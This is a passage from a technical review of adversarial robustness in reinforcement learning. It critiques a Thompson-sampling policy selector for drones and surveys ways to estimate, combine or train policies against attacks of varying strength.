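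The rule comes from *Taming Non-stationary Bandits* (Raj and Kalyani, 2017). An earlier method discounted only the option it had just used, so it could miss an improvement in an option that had once done badly. Their rule discounts every option at every step, which gradually increases the uncertainty about options that haven't been used recently. They also measure regret against the option that is best at each moment, a harder standard than the best single option in hindsight.

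Under this rule, a past result has about 11% of its original weight after ten steps (0.8¹⁰), whereas EXP3 keeps all past results at full weight.

Panda and Guo run the selector for 800 steps at one value of ε, then raise ε by 0.5 and recalculate the probabilities, repeating this up to ε = 2.5. These steps are much quicker than the 800 episodes in the PROTECTED experiments because the selector draws each success from a calculated probability instead of waiting for a flight to end.

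### Results in the drone simulator

The policy trained at α = 0.3 generally scored best, including at every ε from 1.5 to 2.5, but the policy trained at α = 0.2 scored best at ε = 1.0. The ranking can therefore change with attack strength, which is a reason to keep more than one policy. However, stronger attacks did not consistently favor policies trained at a higher α.

The main tests covered 100 episodes with several obstacles and used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes 50 small steps to find a harmful false observation. Panda and Guo compared the selector with an ordinary DDPG policy, policies trained by the two action-share methods of Tessler and colleagues, and a DDPG policy trained on false observations at ε = 1.0. They report that the selector's average reward was about 50% higher, which they link to shorter flight paths. Its proportion of flights without a conflict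 was about 5% higher than that of the policy trained on false observations, and about 10% higher than that of the policy trained by the takeover method. The number of conflicts varied less with the policy trained on false observations, but that policy earned less reward.

A gain of 5% is small for 100 flights. If about 80 flights in 100 are free of conflicts under both methods, chance alone typically produces a difference of nearly six flights. The 50% gain in reward is also hard to interpret. Most of the drone's reward consists of penalties for its remaining distance to the target, with a bonus on arrival, so the total can be near zero, where a percentage change means little.

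In a separate test, a false satellite-navigation signal shifted the drone's apparent position by 0.04 to 0.06 units at each step. The drone stayed close to its intended path with the selector, and the two action-share methods earned notably less reward. This attack is the least like the one the selector trained on, so the result is better evidence of adaptation than the other tests. But the attack is mild unless the errors add up from step to step, because the protected zone around the drone has a radius of 1.5 units, about thirty times the size of the error.

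The tests also don't show how much the switching contributed. Panda and Guo replaced their discounted sampler with undiscounted Thompson sampling, UCB and a rule that usually picks the leading policy but sometimes picks at random. Overall rewards didn't differ significantly, although the discounted version had more conflict-free flights at ε = 2.0 and 2.5. Forgetting old evidence should bring no advantage in those tests, since each used one fixed strength. The discounted version possibly did better because the undiscounted sampler still carried evidence from the weaker attacks earlier in its training.

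The paper does not compare its selector with the α = 0.3 policy used on its own. That policy had the best score at both of those strengths, so an ideal selector that followed the scores would hardly have switched. The policies in the set also trained with random noise added to their network updates, to help them escape poor solutions. The blended-action baseline did not, so some of the advantage over it may come from the noise.

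### Strengths on two different scales

In the theory, an attack is unseen if its ε is not among the training values of α. But ε limits the errors in what the drone observes, while α is the adversary's share of the drone's actions. An attack at ε = 0.3 therefore counts as seen and one at ε = 2.5 as unseen, although none of the five policies trained against false observations.

The experiments test whether training against disturbed actions helps against false observations. That kind of transfer is useful, and in some ways harder, but it doesn't tell us how the set would perform at α = 0.25 or α = 0.6. To find out, Panda and Guo could run the five policies against action adversaries at those strengths and compare them with policies trained at those strengths. The PGD tests at ε = 2.0 and 2.5 were new to the selector only in their method of attack, since both strengths were on its training schedule.

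### Does a small shift mean a high return?

To link the value shift to the return, Panda and Guo assume that a policy's return under attack differs from the ordinary policy's clean return by at most a constant L times the distance. If the clean return is 100 and L = 2, a policy with a distance of 10 earns at least 80, and one with a distance of 20 earns at least 60. The smaller distance gives the better guarantee, but the first policy could still earn 82 and the second 95, in which case the selector would choose the worse one.

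From this assumption, the paper concludes that a policy falls behind the one with the smallest shift by at most L times the difference between their distances, which would be 20 here. This doesn't follow, because the two policies could earn 100 and 60, a gap of 40, and still satisfy the assumption. The assumption supports only a weaker bound, L times the *sum* of the distances. As evidence for the assumption, Panda and Guo cite a nearly linear relationship between the attack strength ε and the value shift, but the assumption is about how the shift relates to the return.

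A more serious problem is that the critic bases its estimate on the false observation, so a successful deception may not change the estimate at all. Suppose an attack makes a nearby obstacle appear far away. Policy C's critic still estimates a value of 10, the same as in the clean case, but the drone hits the obstacle and earns 2. Policy D's critic lowers its estimate to 8, and the drone earns 8. The distance from the clean estimate is 0 for C and 2 for D, so the selector picks C, even though its drone crashes.

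Work on simulated robots gives another reason for caution. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues (2021) trained SAC agents against small shifts in the observed next state and tested them with altered body mass and friction. One adversary followed the critic's gradient towards lower value, and another applied a learned linear transformation. Training against the linear adversary gave the most consistent improvement across tasks. The researchers suggest that the critic is a "very biased" estimate of the true value, so its gradient may point to states where the estimate is unreliable rather than states that are bad for the agent. If this conjecture is right, a large value shift could also reflect an error in the critic.

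The Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy of Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), an earlier method for unknown attacks, is based on the advantage, which measures how much better an action turns out than the policy's average. A signal that includes received rewards can reveal that a critic has been misled, since policy C's critic would predict 10 and the policy would receive 2. The agent would have to wait for some rewards, although a few steps may be enough.

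### The need for clean observations

The distance compares values under attack with values on clean observations. The designer has both in a simulator, but a deployed drone under attack may have only the false observations. If it runs its self-induced attack on those, it measures the effect of a second attack on top of the first.

Panda and Guo describe their selector as estimating value shifts in real time, but in their published algorithm, successes come from the probabilities calculated for the self-induced attack. Such a selector learns which policy resists the agent's own attack at each strength, which helps in deployment only if the real attack affects the policies similarly.

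The drone could store clean value estimates from earlier flights, because the Wasserstein distance compares whole sets of estimates and doesn't need a clean and a false version of the same moment. But an unusual route or crowded airspace would also change the values, and the selector might mistake that change for an attack.

An estimate of the drone's true state could also stand in for the clean reference. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2026) trains a drone controller to use a learned representation of the drone's physical state instead of raw sensor readings, so that it can keep flying under attacks such as GPS spoofing. But if a representation were good enough to provide the clean reference, the drone could fly on it directly and would have less need to choose among policies trained for false observations.

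### Why the selector never becomes certain

Panda and Guo's first theorem states that, while the attack stays the same, the probability of choosing the policy with the smallest shift tends to 1. With a fixed discount below 1, this is false. Each step multiplies the total of all the counts by 0.8 and adds 1, so the total approaches

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5.

The selector never has more than five trials' worth of evidence across all the policies, however long it runs. The beta distributions can therefore only get so narrow, and every policy always has some chance of producing the highest draw.

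That chance can be large. Suppose B succeeds with probability 0.9 and the selector has used it for so long that A's counts have faded to almost nothing. B's counts are then about 4.5 and 0.5, and its draws average 5.5/7, or about 0.79. A's draw is uniform between 0 and 1, so it exceeds B's about 21% of the time. If four policies have faded counts, as could happen in the drone's set of five, the chance that at least one of their draws exceeds B's is about 55%. Panda and Guo chose the multiplier m to give the other policies a 10% chance of selection, so a selector with these starting counts would explore far more than they intended.

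The proof bounds the chance of choosing a worse policy j by

exp(−(μ* − μⱼ)² / (C(1 − γ)²)),

where μ* and μⱼ are the success probabilities of the best policy and policy j, C is a constant and γ is here the selector's discount. The number of steps doesn't appear in this expression, so the bound can't shrink as the selector runs. Raj and Kalyani's own theoretical result is an exact formula for the probability of choosing the worse of two options, and they note that convergence to the best option isn't meaningful when the options keep changing.

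A fixed discount also conflicts with the paper's regret bound. Panda and Guo state that, for K policies, T steps and M changes in the attack, the expected regret grows no faster than √(KMT log T), so the average regret per step would shrink towards zero. That can't happen if the selector keeps using a worse policy on a fixed share of steps.

Bandit researchers avoid this by choosing the discount to suit the problem. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) analyses a discounted form of UCB and sets

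γ = 1 − K^(−1/3) × (T/V)^(−2/3),

where V limits the total change in the options' average rewards. With five policies, a discount of 0.8 suits a problem in which the rewards change by their full range every five steps. Panda and Guo change the attack only every 800 steps. Even if each change moved the rewards by their full range, the formula would give a discount of about 0.993 and a memory of about 150 steps. The formula is for a different selector, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that 0.8 forgets much too fast for their schedule.

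Changing the shape of the distributions wouldn't remove the problem. *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) draws a value for each option from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√N, capped at a maximum, where N is the discounted number of times the selector has used that option. At a discount of 0.8, N can't exceed 5, so unless the cap is lower, the standard deviation never falls below about 0.45, almost half the range of the rewards, which run from 0 to 1.

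### Can a drone keep improving under attack?

The word *antifragile* in the paper's original title describes systems that improve when something disturbs them. The second theorem states that, under an unseen attack, the expected return improves at a rate that stays strictly positive in the limit. This is impossible for a bounded return, and the drone's return is bounded because a flight has a shortest possible path and a fixed bonus for arriving. Even a steady gain of 0.01 points per step would add 10,000 points over a million steps.

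The proof starts from a lower bound on the return and differentiates both sides, but a lower bound can rise while the return stays constant. For example, −1/t rises towards zero as t grows, but it is always a valid lower bound on a constant return of 5. Also, in the proof, the selected policy's value shift settles at the smallest value in the set, after which it can't keep falling.

With five fixed policies, the selector can raise the return only by switching to a better policy, so the gains end once it reaches the best one. The drone can recover part of the return it loses to an attack, but nothing in the argument shows that it earns a higher return under attack than without one.

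### What a repaired version could claim

Several parts of the proposal are still sound. A policy set trained against one kind of disturbance can contain a policy that also works against another kind, and the drone can switch to it without retraining. A designer can calculate value shifts for many policies and attack strengths before deployment, with little computation. If the discount is close to 1 and the attack changes rarely, discounted Thompson sampling will choose the policy with the best score most of the time.

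Experiments are needed to show how often the policy with the smallest value shift also earns the highest return. A designer could measure both in a simulator for each policy under several attacks. If the two measures usually favor the same policy, the drone could use the shift to choose which policy to try first, then use returns to correct the choice later. The check should include attacks designed to deceive the critic, because the shift is most likely to be a poor guide under those attacks.

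### Estimating the disturbance directly

An agent can also try to measure the strength of the disturbance and then pick the policy trained at the strength nearest to its estimate. Engineers use the term "online system identification" for estimating a system's unknown properties while it runs.

How well an agent can choose a policy without waiting for rewards depends on the type of adversary. In the takeover game, a walking robot that can measure what its motors did could count how often their actions differed from its commands. If they differed on 20 of 100 steps, the estimate of α is 0.2, with a standard error of 0.04. After 1,000 steps, the length of one MuJoCo episode, the standard error is about 0.013. This is much faster than comparing returns, which took about 18 episodes with each policy in the earlier example.

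In the blended game, the robot can't determine the adversary's strength, α, from one observation. Suppose the robot commands +1 and its motor receives 0.6. The adversary could have α = 0.2 and an action of −1, or α = 0.4 and an action of 0. If all actions lie between −1 and +1, the robot can conclude only that α is at least 0.2. Strength is even harder to estimate when the adversary falsifies observations, because the robot needs a second sensor or a prediction of its own movement to compare them with, and it can't distinguish a small attack from ordinary sensor error.

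The nearest trained strength isn't always the best choice either. Policies A and B were trained at 0.1 and 0.3, with a midpoint of 0.2, but their robustness profiles cross at about 0.22. At α = 0.21, B is nearer but A earns about 16 points more. That loss is trivial, and the robot can avoid it by looking up the measured profiles. Looking them up would matter more in the drone experiments, because the training values of α don't indicate which policy suits a given ε. As the attack grew, the best-scoring policy changed from the one trained at α = 0.2 to the one trained at α = 0.3.

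An uncertain estimate can favour the policy trained against the stronger adversary. Suppose the robot knows only that α lies between 0.15 and 0.35. With straight lines between the measured points, the returns at the two ends are:

| True strength | Policy A | Policy B | Loss from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.15 | 800 | 675 | 125 |
| α = 0.35 | 275 | 550 | 275 |

Choosing A risks losing 275 points, compared with 125 for B, even though the middle of the range, 0.25, is only slightly above where the profiles cross.

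Recent robotics research shows that disturbance estimates can be useful, although it mostly gives them to one policy as an extra input. In *ADAPT* (2026), a humanoid robot estimates the disturbances acting on its joints and passes the estimates to its walking policy. This policy did better than a baseline with the same network design and training but no estimates, at disturbance magnitudes both inside and outside the training range. On the physical robot, it also resisted pushes more strongly while standing. Because the two policies differed only in this input, the comparison is good evidence that knowing the disturbance helps at strengths the policy never saw.

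*BRACE* (2026) applies a similar idea to a drone avoiding obstacles under unknown disturbances. A filter estimates the current disturbance from past measurements, and a second policy uses the estimate to correct the flight commands of a basic policy. The designer has to choose how fast the estimate may change, because a faster filter follows sudden gusts more closely but also reacts more to measurement noise. The discount in Thompson sampling involves the same trade-off.

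The quadrotor controller in *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) fits a model of the disturbance during flight and adapts to it. Its policy was trained offline on a wide variety of artificial disturbances and then ran on a physical quadrotor without further training.

*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) describes a system that normally uses a fast policy but switches to a slower planner when a signal computed from the current state passes a threshold. Disturbances raised the planner's share of decisions from 18% to 45% on DMControl and from 39% to 82% on Meta-World, two sets of simulated control tasks. In one run, a sudden change in velocity at step 312 triggered the planner for several steps before the fast policy resumed. So an agent can detect a problem and respond within a single episode, before it knows the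 return.

Switching quickly helps only if the alternative is better. On DMControl, the disturbances cut the planner's return by 25% and the fast policy's by 35%. On Meta-World, all the methods had success rates between 47% and 51%, so it made little difference which was in control.

The disturbances in these four studies don't respond to the agent's choices, but an adversary might. It could hold back until the robot estimates a low α and selects policy A, then attack at α = 0.4, where A earns 150 and B would earn 500. The robot's estimate is based on what the adversary has already done, but its policy has to handle what the adversary does next. If the adversary can also falsify the sensor readings behind the estimate, it can influence which policy the robot selects. Keeping B whenever a strong attack remains possible would protect the robot, but B would earn 250 fewer points per episode than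 A when no adversary is present.

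## Can trained policies be combined instead of chosen between?

A walking robot that can't tell how strong the adversary is can combine policies A and B in four ways instead of choosing one. It can pick a policy at random for each episode, pick one at random at every step, average the actions the policies propose (or put them to a vote), or average the weights of their networks to make a single new policy. These methods can produce very different returns.

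### Drawing one policy per episode

If the agent draws policy i with probability wᵢ before the episode and keeps it to the end, its expected return against an attacker ν that doesn't react to the draw is

w₁ J(π₁, ν) + w₂ J(π₂, ν) + …

Drawing one policy at random for each episode earns, on average, the weighted average of the policies' own returns. With equal weights, A and B average 825 when there is no adversary and 325 at α = 0.4. This average can't exceed the better policy's return, so an agent that knows the adversary's strength gains nothing from the draw. For an agent that doesn't know the strength, the draw can reduce the worst-case average loss relative to the better policy. A robot that runs A with probability 5/12, and B otherwise, loses about 146 points on average at both α = 0 and α = 0.4, whereas always running B can lose 250 and always running A can lose 350. In any single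 episode, the robot still loses either nothing or the full difference between the two policies. The draw also can't replace a missing policy, such as the middle route in the three-route example, because mixing two routes that each earn 7 still earns 7.

A random mix of policies scores lower if the attacker can find out which policy the agent drew. In the earlier example with two attackers, an agent that ran policy C three-sevenths of the time and policy D the rest of the time averaged 6 points against either one. An attacker that recognises the policy from the agent's first few moves can choose the attack that holds C to 2 points or D to 3, which lowers the average to about 2.6.

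Hiding which policy was drawn may not be enough either. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), a study of attackers that act as opponents in multi-agent games, reports that choosing from a set of policies gives limited protection when the attacker has access to all of them. One possible reason is that the policies share a weakness, so one attack works against all of them.

Researchers can find good probabilities for the draw by solving a game in which both sides choose their policies at random. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) uses policy space response oracles, a method that keeps a population of policies for each side and repeatedly trains a new one to do as well as possible against a mixture of the other side's. The goal is an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing its mixture alone. In some games, the method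 takes exponentially long in the worst case.

### Drawing at every step, averaging and voting

Drawing one of two policies at every step of an H-step episode can produce 2ᴴ different sequences of policies. The robustness profiles measure only the two sequences that use the same policy throughout, so the return can be far from the average of the two profiles.

Suppose a drone is flying straight at a pillar. Policy L always steers left (−1) and policy R always steers right (+1). The drone is four steps from the pillar and gets past only if it steers to the same side on all four. It earns 10 points for getting past and nothing if it crashes.

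| Operation | Average return | Networks to run per step |
|---|---|---|
| Policy L or policy R alone | 10 | 1 |
| One draw per episode | 10 | 1 |
| One draw per step | 1.25 | 1 |
| Average of the two actions | 0 | 2 |

The four draws, one at each step, all agree with probability 2/16, which gives 1.25 points. The averaged action is always 0, so the drone flies into the pillar that either policy alone would have avoided.

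Most real policies respond to the drone's position. Once a few random draws have moved the drone left, policy R may steer left too, so the per-step draw would usually do better than in this example. Averaging doesn't benefit in this way, because it keeps the drone exactly on the line where the two policies disagree.

Averaging works better when the policies have the same plan and differ only in small errors. If the right motor command is 0.5 and two policies command 0.4 and 0.7, the average of 0.55 is closer than either. Averaging actions also differs from averaging action *probabilities*. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (2022) includes a baseline that gives one policy N different descriptions of the environment, c₁ to c_N, and combines the results as

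π(a | s) = [ π(a | s, c₁) + … + π(a | s, c_N) ] / N.

Sampling an action from this formula is the same as picking one of the N versions at random at each step and taking its action. In the drone example, the drone would steer left or right, never straight ahead. The takeover and blended forms of the action share differ in the same way, since takeover uses one of two actions and blending mixes them.

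Voting avoids choosing a compromise that no policy proposed. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) splits its agents into groups, trains one policy per group and takes a majority vote when the actions are discrete. For continuous actions, it uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposed actions. If three policies propose −1, −0.9 and +1, the median is −0.9, while the mean is −0.3. But with only two policies, every point between their proposals has the same total distance, so the median could still mean flying at the pillar.

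Voting has a further weakness when the policies were trained at different adversary strengths. Suppose a designer trains policies at α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Under a strong attack, the first three may agree on a risky action and outvote the one policy trained for those conditions. The result depends on how many policies the designer trained in each part of the range, which is unrelated to the strength the agent is facing.

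### Averaging network weights

If two policies have networks of the same shape, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, a designer can make a new one by setting every weight to

θ = (1 − w) θ₁ + w θ₂.

Averaging the weights of two trained policies gives a new policy that needs no further training and takes no more compute to run than either original. However, a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, so the average of two good networks can be useless.

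A tiny network with two hidden units shows why. Each unit multiplies the input x by a weight and replaces any negative result with zero, and the output is a weighted sum of the two units:

| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| Second | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
| Average | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The first two networks compute the same thing, but their units have swapped roles. When we average them, the weights cancel and the output is always zero. When two networks start from different random weights, their corresponding units generally end up with different roles. When they start from the same trained weights, the units usually keep the same roles, provided later training doesn't move the weights too far. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) finds that straight-line averaging typically works only if the networks shared the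 early part of their training or one network's units are re-ordered to match the other's.

Image classification provided the first clear evidence for robust networks. In 2022, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, trained two networks independently on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. One trained normally and the other on images altered by up to 4/255 per pixel. Averaging their weights gave the following accuracies:

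| Weight on the ordinary network | No attack | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.88% | 56.19% |
| 0.1 | 28.72% | 8.56% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 78.56% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 82.64% | 0.00% |

Averaging the two networks' weights equally gave accuracy hardly better than guessing, which would be right 0.1% of the time. Mixing in even a tenth of the ordinary network's weights removed most of the robustness.

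They then trained a single network on both kinds of image, with one set of values for clean images and another for attacked ones in 768 of its 86 million parameters. As an average of the two sets shifted from the clean values toward the attacked ones, the network smoothly lost accuracy on clean images and gained robustness. On eight test sets, ImageNet and altered versions of it, the best average of the two sets had a mean accuracy of 61.23%. An ensemble that ran the network in both modes and averaged the output probabilities reached 62.18%, but needed twice the computation. An ensemble of two independently trained networks needed the same doubled computation and reached only 58.99%. Sharing most of the network therefore mattered more than the choice between averaging weights and averaging outputs.

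In effect, this experiment mixes training at ε = 0 with training at ε = 4/255, so it is the closest analogue to mixing policies trained at two adversary strengths. But all the attacks on the mixtures used ε = 4/255, so the results don't show how a mixture would perform at an intermediate strength such as 2/255.

A year later, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, mixed classifiers robust to different *types* of attack. Each type limited a different measure of the attacker's change to an image: the largest change to any pixel, the Euclidean length of the whole change or the sum of all the changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, they trained one robust network and fine-tuned copies of it for the other types. Changing each network's share of the mixture moved robustness gradually from one type to another,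 and some mixtures were more robust to a type than the network trained for it. However, the best mixture withstood all three types on 42.0% of images, compared with 47.2% for a network trained on all three together.

### Weight averaging in reinforcement learning

In 2023, Rame, Couairon and colleagues, in *Rewarded soups*, applied weight averaging to reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained network on different rewards and averaged the results. Their working hypothesis was that, for every reward R,

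R((1 − w) θ₁ + w θ₂) ≥ (1 − w) R(θ₁) + w R(θ₂).

The right-hand side is the expected reward from randomly choosing one of the two networks for each episode. Under the hypothesis, the averaged network therefore does at least as well as this random choice on each reward, and it can do better.

One of the tasks was to make a simulated humanoid walk. The reward was its speed minus a penalty on large actions, with a penalty coefficient of 0 for a "risky" policy and 1 for a "cautious" one. Policies made by averaging the weights of these two satisfied the hypothesis and offered useful compromises. A policy trained directly with a coefficient of 0.5 did slightly better than the averages but required another training run. If the same held for adversary strengths, a designer could expect a weight average to be a reasonable but slightly worse substitute for training at the intermediate strength.

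Rame and colleagues also show that averaging networks' weights approximates averaging their outputs when the weights are close together. In an image-captioning task, averaging the outputs did better but doubled the computation needed to run the system. The approximation can be a problem for policies that output actions. If one policy passes the pillar on the left and the other on the right, averaging their actions could mean flying straight ahead, and averaging their weights may do the same.

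Weight averaging has since worked on physical robots. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a general-purpose robot policy on 50 to 100 demonstrations of a new task, then averaged the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Success in unfamiliar scenes was about 40% higher than with the best earlier fine-tuning methods. On a real robot arm, ordinary fine-tuning succeeded 70–80% of the time in the demonstrated setting but only 30–50% in new ones. In new settings, the averaged policy succeeded nearly 80% of the time at wiping a whiteboard and over 60% of the time at putting plates in a rack.

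The choice of w mattered. In simulation, averages too close to the original policy had almost no success at the new task. For the robot arm, Yadav and colleagues tried w = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in one unfamiliar scene, then used the best value in the others. These policies learned by imitating demonstrations, without an adversary.

### The missing test

No one appears to have published an experiment that averages the actions or weights of policies trained at different adversary strengths and tests the result at a strength none of them trained on. The HalfCheetah agents in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* would be natural candidates for weight averaging, because they all started from one pre-trained agent. The averages might not work, because the agents trained for longer after they separated than before, and their weights may have drifted far apart. The experiment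 would take little compute, since it requires no training, only tests of a few averages at magnitudes between the trained ones. To be worth using, an average should beat the better of the two original policies at the same magnitude.

Even if averaging worked, the agent would still have to find the right w for an unknown strength. A designer could make several averages in advance and let a bandit algorithm choose among them. The averages would need no further training, but each extra option would slow down the algorithm.

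### Methods that need only one trained policy

An agent can also gain robustness after training without a second policy, for example by cleaning up the observations before the policy receives them. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) combines several such defences around one policy, including a network that tries to reconstruct the clean input. In one test, a simple attack that takes a single step along the gradient cut the average reward from 30.63 to 5.87, and the defences raised it to 18.38, recovering about half of the loss. In another, the reward fell from 11.93 to 2.90 and recovered almost completely, to 11.49. An attacker that took the defences into account could probably do more damage.

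Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in June, instead add cautious planning to an agent that trained without an adversary. Their agent already has a learned model of how its actions change the state. Before each action, it does the following:

1. It simulates possible sequences of actions in the model, starting from what the trained policy would do.
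2. After each simulated step, it shifts the predicted state, by up to a chosen distance, in the direction that most reduces the estimated future return.
3. It cuts a simulation short if several copies of the model disagree too much about what happens next.
4. It adjusts the actions to improve the predicted return under these unfavourable shifts, and repeats the process, seven times in all.

The distance in the second step acts like an adversary strength, but the designer can change it after deployment without retraining. The designer still has to choose a suitable value, since on Hopper the method worked well at distances from 0.045 to 0.075 but got worse at 0.12.

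The researchers tested the agents on Hopper with altered body mass and friction, and on Reacher with altered damping and gear ratio, using five training seeds. Returns fell less than with the original policy in every case, although the paper shows the gains only as curves. Planning without the unfavourable shifts was often no more robust than the original policy, but on Reacher it accounted for much of the improvement. Without the third step, planning on Reacher did worse than the original policy because the agent exploited errors in its model.

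These tests changed the robot's physics but didn't include a live attacker. If an attacker falsified the observations, the agent would plan from the wrong state, and the method wouldn't correct that.

Planning also takes time. On four types of graphics card, each decision took 0.014 to 0.024 seconds on Reacher and 0.09 to 0.15 on Hopper. Reacher needs an action every 0.02 simulated seconds, so the method is about fast enough to run in real time. Hopper needs one every 0.008 seconds, so planning is at least eleven times too slow. The Hopper timings are for simulations 20 steps deep, but the paper's listed setting is 40, so planning may take even longer.

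*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a much lighter method, TEMPO, which keeps training the policy while the robot walks and needs no rewards. TEMPO leaves the critic from the original training unchanged and adjusts the policy's weights towards actions to which the critic assigns high values. It also favours actions for which the critic's prediction is less certain, to stop the policy from optimising towards overconfident estimates. It stores up to about 16,000 observations, prioritising situations with low estimated value, and makes one update every 128 steps.

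In simulation, a four-legged robot carried extra weight on either slippery or rocky ground. TEMPO raised the average reward across eight combinations of weight and ground from 11.18 to 14.09. Following the critic without TEMPO's other two features gave 12.48. The largest gain came with 5 kg on the body and the rougher of two rocky surfaces, where the reward rose from 7.8 to 14.6.

The researchers also attached weights to two legs of a physical robot and let it adapt for four minutes. Its average score for following speed commands then rose from 89.8 to 98.7, out of a possible 150. The robot takes 50 control steps per second and updated once every 128 steps, so it made fewer than 100 updates. All the computation ran on four of the robot's processor cores, only one of which handled the adaptation, and the stored observations took up about 3 MiB of memory.

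TEMPO changes the policy's weights, so it is a small form of retraining. Any robustness profile the designer measured before deployment may no longer describe the policy. In simulation, adapted policies performed as well as the original once conditions returned to normal.

An adversary that falsifies observations would be a harder test, because it can distort the critic's estimates, as it could with the drone's selector. Here the robot would choose an overrated action and then train itself to repeat it.

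## When is it better to train one policy over a range of strengths?

Selecting and combining both use existing policies. A designer who can still train can instead train one policy against many strengths, so that the agent doesn't have to select or combine policies after deployment. During training, the designer can draw the adversary's strength at random, raise it on a fixed schedule or adjust it to the agent's progress. The policy can also take the current strength as an input, but then the deployed agent has to estimate that strength.

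### What a single policy gives up

The agent with three routes to its goal shows the trade-off. Suppose α can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and the designer draws it at random for each training episode without showing it to the agent. The agent then learns the middle route, which has the highest average return at 7.3, compared with 7 for each of the others. The middle route earns 1.5 less than the short route at α = 0 and 0.9 less than the long route at α = 0.6, but the agent doesn't need to know α.

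A policy that receives the true α as an input can take the best route every time, and averages about 7.78. A policy set with only the short and long routes averages 7.75 if its selector always picks the better one, but 6.25 if it always picks the worse one. If the selector is equally reliable at every α, it has to be right in 70% of episodes to match the middle route. It can be wrong more often if most of its mistakes happen near α = 0.3, where the short and long routes earn about the same.

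Training on random strengths has no special benefit in this example. As α rises, the returns of the short and middle routes fall linearly and the long route's return stays the same, so only the average strength matters, and training at exactly 0.3 would produce the same policy. Random magnitudes helped on HalfCheetah, probably because the specialists had learned to handle shifts of one exact size.

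| Approach | What the designer needs for training | What the agent needs at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy set | A list of strengths and a policy for each | Returns or an estimate of the strength, to choose a policy |
| Random strength | A range and how often to draw each value | Nothing extra |
| Fixed schedule | The order of the strengths and the time spent at each | Nothing extra |
| Adaptive strength | A maximum, and a rule for when an attack is too strong | Nothing extra |
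| Strength as an input | A range, and the true strength in each episode | An estimate of the current strength |

### Random draws and fixed schedules

Random draws are the simplest of these methods, but the designer has to decide how often each strength should appear. If a robot will work undisturbed 90% of the time, drawing strengths evenly gives too little weight to its normal conditions. It also spends as much training time on attacks the agent already handles, or could never handle, as on those it could learn from.

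A schedule that gradually raises the adversary's strength lets the agent learn the basic task before it faces strong attacks. The linear increase that Zhang and colleagues used in 2020 does this, but it is meant to reach one target strength, and the agent may lose some of its skill at lower strengths along the way. If the strength setting is only an upper limit, the adversary could still use weak attacks late in training, but training gives it little incentive to.

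### Adjusting the strength to the agent's progress

Two methods from 2024 adjusted the strength automatically instead of fixing it. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (Liu, Kuang and Wang, 2024) set the action share according to the distance between the agent's action and the adversary's. This method needed one training run per task instead of a search over fixed values of α. Its training returns stayed close to those of ordinary SAC on most tasks, and it performed better under changes in body mass and friction than the same method with randomly drawn strengths.

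In *LiRA*, Kobayashi (2024) instead lets the designer set a tolerance. The agent learns two models that predict what happens next, one with the disturbance as an input and one without it. If the gap in their accuracy exceeds the tolerance, the adversary becomes weaker, and otherwise it becomes stronger. A four-legged robot trained this way learned to respond to external forces from less than two hours of real-world data.

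Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, derived a rule for raising the strength. Their adversary changes the probabilities of what happens after each action, and its strength k limits how far those probabilities may move from the simulator's. After each round of training, the rule sets

new k = k + c × [ 2u(k_max − k) − P ].

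Here k_max is the target strength, u is how hard the designer pushes towards it, and c is the step size. P is the rate at which the policy's worst-case return would fall if the adversary became slightly stronger. A neural network estimates P during training, so the designer doesn't need to test the policy at several strengths.

Suppose k = 0.2, k_max = 1, u = 1 and c = 0.05. If P = 1, the strength rises to 0.2 + 0.05 × (1.6 − 1) = 0.23. If P = 2, the policy is more fragile and the strength falls to 0.18. If P stayed at 1, the strength would settle at 0.5, where the two terms cancel, and never reach the target, so the designer has to choose u large enough for the task. P can also be misleading. A policy that earns nothing under any conditions has no return to lose, so its P is zero and the rule would raise the strength even though the policy has learned nothing.

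Satheesh and colleagues report that, under various disturbances, their method's average return was 24.1% higher than that of ordinary training, fixed strengths or simpler schedules. Because the figure combines these different baselines, we can't tell how much of the gain came from adapting the strength and how much from raising it gradually.

### How reward-preserving attacks work

The methods so far mostly set one strength for a whole stage of training. But the same shift in the observation can be harmless on open ground and fatal on a narrow bridge, so *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* chooses a new strength at every step, based on how much return the agent could still earn.

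The designer first sets a preservation level p between 0 and 1. In any situation, let "nominal" be the best return the agent could still earn with no attacks, and "worst" the best it could earn against the most damaging attacks allowed. An attack is acceptable if a policy adapted to it could still earn

worst + p × (nominal − worst).

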